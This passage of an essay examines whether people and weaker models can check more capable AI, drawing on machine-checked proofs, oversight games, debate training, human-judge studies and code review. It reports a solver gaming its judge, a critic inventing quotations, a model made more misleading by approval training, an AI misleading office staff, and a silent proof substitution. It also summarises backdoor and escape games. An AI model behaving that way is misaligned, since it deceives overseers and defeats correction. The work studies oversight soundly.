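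The judge might also have to rule on a step that uses unfamiliar terms. Suppose the debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, and that no functor has more than one left adjoint. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that there is only one free functor. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether people can do this reliably and whether a dishonest debater could slip in a flawed step that looks logical, and only experiments with real judges can settle these questions.

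As with proof-carrying code, someone also has to state the question exactly. A hospital can ask exactly whether any roster for 29 nurses satisfies a given set of rules, but it may most want to know whether a roster will harm anyone, which is not an exact question. Debaters could divide that question into smaller ones, such as whether a nurse who works four nights in a row makes more mistakes with medicines. The judge would still have to decide which effects count as harm, and a debate can miss a harm that isn't covered by the question or considered by the judge.

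Mathematical proofs raise a different difficulty. A mathematical question is exact, but a proof is usually an unstable argument, because one false step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that depend on human judgement.

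## Machine-checked proofs that no person has followed

Mathematical claims are exact, so mathematics is the best place to find out whether checking a certificate can replace following an argument. Mathematicians and philosophers have debated this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border always differ (the four-colour theorem).

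Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered one with the fewest regions. They showed, largely by hand, that this map must contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest, because some smaller map would also need five colours. So no map needs five. The computer ran for over a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

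### Tymoczko and Burge

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) asked whether such a proof gives mathematical knowledge of the traditional kind. He thought traditional proofs are *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can follow the whole proof. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the four-colour proof, so he argued that people believe the theorem partly on empirical evidence that the machine and its program worked properly.

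He compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius. Other mathematicians check the genius's early proofs and find them correct. Later the genius announces results whose proofs are too long to write out, and the others accept them on his word.

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, Tyler Burge (1998) replied that relying on a computer need not make knowledge of a theorem empirical. Someone who works through a long proof on paper relies on eyesight to read it and on memory to keep track of earlier results. Burge held that eyesight and memory give the person access to the proof but are not part of the reason for believing the theorem. He argued that people are entitled to accept what a source presents as true, as long as they understand it and have no reason for doubt, and that computers can be sources of this kind.

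Tymoczko and Burge disagree about what kind of knowledge this is, but both allow that people can know a theorem whose proof nobody has followed. That counts against premise (5), that checking requires predicting or following. But Burge's entitlement ends when there is a reason for doubt, and an overseer has such a reason when the AI agent gains from the overseer's approval. The overseer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

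Mathematicians wanted something similar after 1998, when Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. This proof also relied on long computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that after four years of work, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were "99% sure" it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer verify every step, which took from 2003 to 2014. Until very recently, writing proofs in a form that computers can verify was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*), but AI systems can now do it in hours.

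### What Lean checks

Most of these systems write in Lean, a programming language that is also a *proof assistant*, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. Lean treats a proof that A implies B as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. It checks that the function's input is a proof of A, much as other programming languages check that a function that takes a number isn't given text. A long proof combines millions of these steps.

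A small part of Lean called the *kernel* does the final checking. The rest of Lean, which is much larger, translates the notation people and AI systems use into the kernel's simple language. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages because different versions are unlikely to share a bug.

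The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with a faulty definition. In a simplified version, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The textbook then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Since r doesn't exist either, the claim isn't about any number. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the claim.

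So a person still has to read the statement of a theorem and the definitions it uses. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends asking four questions about any proof that someone describes as verified in Lean:

- Is the formal statement the right one?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

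Software can do most of the work on the last three. Only the first requires someone who understands the mathematics, and that person doesn't have to read the proof.

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 12 years to read it, whereas one of the independent kernels checked it in 28 minutes.

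The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have misstated it. Two independent tools confirmed that his code proved exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof's main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so none of them was "proved" by adding it as an axiom.

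Alpöge said he had not himself mastered all the mathematics surrounding the argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which also reports that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a Lean proof and a paper for people to read, and mathematicians found that they could trust the result without learning much from it. The result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth external force can form a vortex whose speed grows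 without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI gave the problem to about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time. They reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the paper is 166 pages long.

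Suppose an overseer had wanted to read everything the agents wrote. A token is about 0.75 English words, and a person reads about 250 words a minute:

130 billion tokens × 0.75 = 97.5 billion words

97.5 billion words ÷ 250 = 390 million minutes = 6.5 million hours

This would take one person more than 3,000 years of full-time work. Keeping up with the agents during the 88 hours would have required about 74,000 people reading day and night. These figures are rough, because formulas and computer code don't divide into tokens the way English does. They also cover the whole search, which probably included many failed attempts that the final proof doesn't use.

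The paper is far shorter, and at 400 words a page, it would take less than five hours to read at the same speed. But two weeks after its release, mathematicians were still trying to work out what it meant. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas fit together. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

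Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, called the paper "terribly written". Buckmaster had expected a deeper understanding of the equations to provide tools for studying other complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence. Knowing only that the equations can break down provides none of these tools.

Few mathematicians doubted the result. Gómez-Serrano said that OpenAI's Lean code had compiled as expected, and that on this basis the community seemed to agree that the result was correct. Mathematicians accepted it before they understood the proof's strategy, whereas in the four-colour proof they had understood the strategy and left only the checking of cases to a computer.

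### A certificate for the theorem, not the paper

Bastounis and colleagues argue that this confidence should not extend to the written paper. They begin with a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a false proof of it:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, because both factors are at least zero

The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the product is −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. Anyone who treated this as a check of the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was sound.

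They found a similar mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. One step of the paper takes a smooth function F and undoes a derivative in one direction, which gives a new function G. The proof needs a limit on how sharply G can vary. Write ‖F‖ₖ for the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order k reaches. The two versions of the estimate are:

| Where it appears | Estimate |
|---|---|
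| Paper | ‖G‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Closest Lean theorem | ‖G‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The paper's claimed estimate controls G using four more derivatives of F than of G, while the Lean theorem uses five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker. It was strong enough for the rest of the Lean proof, but it does not establish the paper's estimate. Bastounis and colleagues traced the difference to the proofs of the two estimates, which sum different infinite series. They also found that a later estimate about pressure has a different bound and a substantially different proof in Lean.

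An AI system's Lean proof can differ from the written proof it is based on, because the system revises its Lean version until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process compares the result with the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the system can produce an accepted proof only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence, but it means the Lean check certifies the theorem and not the 166 pages. A mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results has to check it separately. An overseer could face the same problem if an agent supplied a valid certificate for a decision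 and a readable explanation, because the certificate would be no evidence that the explanation was right.

In the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no AI system, even one with a device that solves the halting problem, can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation into Lean. Their proof uses definitions like that of n above, for which the translator has to know whether the number exists. Like Rice's theorem, this result doesn't stop an expert from comparing a particular paper with a particular Lean file. But the comparison is laborious. Bastounis and colleagues describe manually checking just two estimates as "delicate and highly time consuming".

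AI has not done this comparison reliably either. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Other AI systems did most of the work of checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He could not find an accurate formalisation.

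### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases. If it is false, for every δ greater than zero, however small, some method needs no more than about 2^(δn) steps. P could still differ from NP, but many results about how hard other problems are would lose their support because they assume the hypothesis.

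OpenAI published the AI's output and asked a group of experts to examine and explain it. The group includes the scientists who proposed the exponential time hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Anthropic has also produced a claimed disproof. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported on 7 November that experts had not yet reached a conclusion.

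In the same announcement, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically consistent without approximations. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had proved that it was consistent in this sense. The proof would answer half of another million-dollar problem. The other half, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, remains open.

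OpenAI gave its 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private during their review. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

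The formal statement of the Yang–Mills theorem was much harder to read than that of the Riemann Hypothesis. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, their statement of 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. It was harder to tell whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. Its formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, and the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. Without people who knew the subject well enough to notice the gap, the computer would have certified a proof that did not establish what OpenAI had announced.

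The committee also released all the remaining material it had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, responded in a blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He denies that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. He also objects to OpenAI describing part of the other material as a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, because that part has no Higgs field, which is essential to the model. Woit had only looked through the material, so his verdict on its overall value is less informative than a full review. But his objection about the Higgs field doesn't depend on whether the proof is valid, and no proof checker could have produced it.

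### Which decisions could come with a certificate

These cases show that premise (5) fails in practice as well as in theory when a claim is stated formally and people have read that statement correctly.

Some decisions by AI agents could meet this condition. A hospital could ask its agent for a Lean proof that no roster for 29 nurses satisfies the rules. The head nurse would have to read the formal version of the rules, perhaps with help, but not the billions of cases in the proof. A company could also demand a proof that its payment program sends money only to accounts on an approved list.

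The head nurse would still have to read the rules carefully. Suppose the hospital limits night shifts, but the formal version of the rule counts only shifts that start after midnight. The agent could then give a nurse ten shifts in a row from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and supply a valid proof that the roster satisfies every rule. Similarly, a proof can show that the payment program pays only the accounts on the list, but somebody still has to find out whether a fraudster owns one of them.

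Success in mathematics may also make people seem better at checking AI in general than they are. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a comment on the proof by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that its methods will extend to "anything you can definitely test". Developers can use a definite test to train a model, and overseers can use the same test to check its work. AI may therefore improve fastest on the tasks that people can check best.

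Most practical decisions, such as which applicant to hire or whether a customer's complaint is fair, have no definite test. Formally stating what makes such a decision right would probably be harder than stating the Yang–Mills problem. Physicists and mathematicians had decades of work on that problem to draw on, and the first formal theorem was still too weak.

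## How well people and weaker models check stronger AI in practice

When a decision has no definite test, a person or another AI system has to judge it. Only measurement can show how often these judgments are correct. Measurement is also needed to test premises (1) and (2), that the overseer's budget is fixed and that an agent's decisions can outgrow it.

### How long the work has become

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures length by the time human experts need, using over a hundred software tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

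chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's *50% time horizon* is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If b were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

METR's task-length estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A reviewer could redo about 17 of the 3.5-minute tasks in an hour, but would need two working days to redo one 16-hour task.

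These figures are rough. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart can't show how far beyond that the newest models go. The figures also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR introduced a new set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). A correction in March 2026 then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. On the new tasks, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is almost sevenfold growth per year.

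Time horizons support premise (2) only indirectly. They measure how long a person would need to do the work, and checking it may be much quicker. METR also relies mainly on tasks that software can score, which are the easiest to check. But as time horizons lengthen, checking an agent by redoing its work becomes less practical. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so someone still has to identify the failures.

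### Four oversight games

In Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. The results take the form of *Elo ratings*, a system from chess that predicts how often one player beats another. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

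An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of games. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the overseer wins about 9%.

Each model has two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues plotted the game ratings against the general ones. They expected each curve to be flat for models too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again once models play as well as possible. A simple counting game produced all three parts of the curve. For the four oversight games, they fitted lines to the ratings and used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer on the general scale.

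| Game | The overseer's task | As general ratings rise | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters has the right answer | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor decides whether a program has a hidden fault that a chosen input triggers | Both sides improve, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
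| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improve, the escaping AIs barely do | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would already be right half the time.

These estimates assume the overseer can work in stages, which Engels and colleagues call *nested scalable oversight*. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted to oversee a still stronger one, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose that each extra point of general rating adds one point to the game rating, and that the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally capable. Against a system 400 general points stronger, the overseer has a 50% chance of success. With one model halfway between them, the chance is 76% at each of two stages, or 58% overall. With two evenly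 spaced models between them, the chance at each of three stages rises to 82%, but the overall chance falls to 56%. The percentages in the table use the number of stages that gives the highest overall chance.

They also extrapolate, because no pair of models in the experiments had a 400-point gap. The tested models' general ratings run from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. The models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones now exist.

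In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable models. The result therefore doesn't show that better attackers are better at evading detection. Even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest auditors.

The games leave out a lot that matters in real oversight. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, but a model that learned to deceive during training might behave differently. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out. The formula for several stages also assumes that they are independent, although an error at one stage could make the next one harder. No human took part as an overseer. A gap in general ratings reflects differences in knowledge, skill and computation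 together, so these results can't show how much of the overseer's difficulty comes from having less computing power.

### Training against a weaker judge

A model that trains against a judge has many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether debate reduces this problem. They trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems. A smaller model read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right, and its approval was the solver's reward.

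The judge stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what was happening.

With only a solver and a judge, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though its reward kept rising. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting mistakes in how its work is judged. For example, by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained comments that imitated the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

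In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, whose reward went up whenever the solver's went down. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because when the right answers are unknown, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

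But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training. A drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

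The critic's instructions made little difference by the end of training because the reward overrode them. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it had learned to quibble about the wording of the problems. The solver also reached about the usual accuracy after training, even when the researchers told it to give wrong answers. They describe the solver experiment as a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

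Another experiment bears directly on premise (1) because it reduced the judge's budget. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts got worse faster, and the critic began to bluff, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution. Adding a third turn, in which the solver, the stronger model, answered the critic, brought accuracy almost back to the level of the two-turn debate with the normal judge.

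The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when the researchers trained it to do so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So a stronger system may be able to identify the right answer and be trained to argue for it, but still fail to persuade a weaker judge. The theorems on debate avoid this problem by assuming that the judge rules correctly on the final step.

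These results all come from mathematics problems with definite answers. The judge and the solver come from the same family of models, so they may resemble each other more than a person resembles an advanced AI. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues also made the solver more accurate, but that reward hacking got worse as the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. They suspect that the problems in that experiment were too easy.

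### People judging AI answers

In some experiments, human judges have answered questions more accurately with a debate than without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges questions about stories they could not read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% after questioning one such person, who might have been arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one.

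In both experiments the judges lacked information rather than computation, because given time to read the story they could have answered many of the questions themselves. Kenton and colleagues write that the results are more mixed when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about an overseer who can see everything an agent saw but can't work through it.

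In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people about three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The researchers compared answers from before and after the model's training on human approval, a standard way of improving chatbots. After this training, people accepted 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers to reading questions and 18 points more of the faulty programs. The model had become more convincing but not more accurate. The time limits were the same before and after, so the extra mistakes came from how the model now presented its answers. With a whole day, people might still have caught many of the wrong answers.

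A reviewer can also go wrong by trusting the machine. Mitchell and colleagues discuss two tendencies that psychologists have studied for decades. *Automation bias* leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT available. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

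So wrong advice led to worse diagnoses than correct advice did, even among doctors whose training had covered the need to check the advice. Because no group worked without advice, the trial can't show how much of the difference came from errors misleading one group and how much from correct advice helping the other.

### Code review at one company

Laboratory studies usually last minutes or hours, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software company for 28 months, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. A *pull request* is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

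The company reached the target in the tenth month. By April 2026, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI was writing about 90% of them. The company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
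| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People commented on more pull requests after the change, even though the percentage fell. Suppose there were 100 pull requests before the change and 310 after it. People commented on 39 of the first group and about 65 of the second, an increase of about two-thirds, which is only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

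This is what premise (1) would predict. Each person did roughly a fixed amount of careful review, and the extra work went through with a silent approval or without human review. (A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since someone may read a change closely and have nothing to say about it.)

The consequences for code quality are less clear. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught most of the mistakes, the earlier human reviews may not have been catching many, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in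 quality, but not against a gradual one.

The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and the developers chose when to start using it. Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They report that AI has increased the number and size of pull requests, and that some people who submit them take too little responsibility for their contents. The resulting fatigue can lead reviewers to skim or skip reviews. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

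### Experts who already knew the problem

Reviewers do better when they have plenty of time and know the subject well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the main questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

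The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second, the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He could find the flaw in the finished paper's argument without following the six days of computation behind it. This is evidence against premise (5), that checking requires predicting or following.

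But the check relied on reviewers who had already spent months on the same questions, and grading took days. Kirgis and colleagues say this is why they could study only two papers. An organisation that relied on reviewers like these would need experts who had nearly done the work themselves, which would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

AI reviewers were cheaper and found many of the same problems. Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished document and never recommended acceptance. But this reviewer listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter reviewer can distinguish good papers from bad ones or rejects everything.

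The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The weaknesses were also easy for an expert to see, so the study doesn't test whether they would have caught a single hidden error in a convincing paper.

Even human research is hard to judge. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, gave the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. People did almost all of that research. Disagreement among reviewers about an AI agent's research is therefore not enough to show that the agent used more computation than they could match.

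### When more time would not help

A reviewer may miss a bug because they had too little time to find it, or because they had enough time but approved the change without looking. Only the first case supports the argument against human checking, because that argument is about limits on computation. Organisations can reduce approvals without review even if reviewers think no faster.

Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied may have lacked both the time and the incentive to review carefully. They had twice as many pull requests, and the official target counted merged changes rather than careful reviews, so they got no credit for slowing down to examine one. The data can't separate these causes, but an experiment could, by halving some reviewers' load and keeping the target the same. If those reviewers then commented more often, lack of time was at least part of the problem.

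People can stop paying attention even when their workload is manageable. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep receiving requests from an agent stop looking closely at what they approve. They connect this to the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. She argued that the better an automatic system works, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared on the rare occasions when they have to step in. Longer shifts would give operators more time but probably make them less attentive. Breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI are more promising remedies.

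Interfaces cause other failures. The information a reviewer needs may be scattered across an agent's plans, messages and tool settings, some of which change or disappear while the agent works. A clerk could verify one line of a delivery agent's calculation in a second but still spend an hour looking for it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two measures, neither of which gives a reviewer more computing power. Agents would finish a sensible unit of work and then show all its changes together, and reviewers would write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, to reduce anchoring.

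Mitchell and colleagues review other people's research and argue for a position, but they ran no experiment of their own. Some of their evidence about agents comes from early studies and developers' accounts of their own experience, so the size of these effects is uncertain. They do describe a good way to measure the effects, by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. By varying the time limit, the display and the rewards separately, an employer could tell from the counts which mattered most.

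Failures of attention may also make future systems harder to check. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are easy to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop that nobody has measured in human overseers. Something similar happened to the machine judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. As the solver learned to win the judge's approval, the judge's evaluations shrank to a sixth of their original length, even though nobody had reduced its computing budget.

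## Oversight that does not check every decision

A bank oversees its customers' purchases without studying every one. It sets a credit limit, reviews a small share of transactions, and looks hardest at the kinds that most often turn out to be fraud. An overseer could treat an AI agent the same way. Oversight might then be possible even if step (6) of the argument, that the overseer cannot check the agent's decision, is true of most decisions.

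### Limits on what an agent may do

Suppose a company gives an agent a prepaid card for office supplies and tops the card up to $500 every Monday. The agent cannot spend more than $500 a week with the card, however much computation it does, and the overseer knows this without predicting any purchases. For the same reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Whether control is adequate depends on which actions people permit and what those actions could lead to.

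Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. In the first, it sold metal cubes below cost. In a later one, at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Hardly anyone would have predicted the fish order, but the business was so small that the losses were trivial. Claude also misled staff, which a spending limit would not have prevented.

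A cap limits only the quantity it applies to, which here is the amount charged to the card. The agent might still buy something dangerous for $20, or use its email account to agree to a $50,000 contract without using the card. Total spending also grows with the number of agents, so a thousand agents with such cards could spend $500,000 a week.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied how many different responses a regulator needs. His regulators ranged from thermostats to animals, and the same question applies to an overseer. He described regulation as a game in which a disturbance determines the row of a table, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

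| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator can always produce outcome *a* here by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it cannot produce *a* when disturbance 3 occurs.

Ashby's law covers tables with a row for each disturbance and a column for each of the regulator's responses, in which no column contains the same outcome twice. To repeat an outcome, the regulator must use a different column for each row. Once it has used all its columns, the next row produces a new outcome. A table with r rows and c columns therefore leaves at least r/c different outcomes. For example, a regulator with 10 responses and 1,000 disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below 100.

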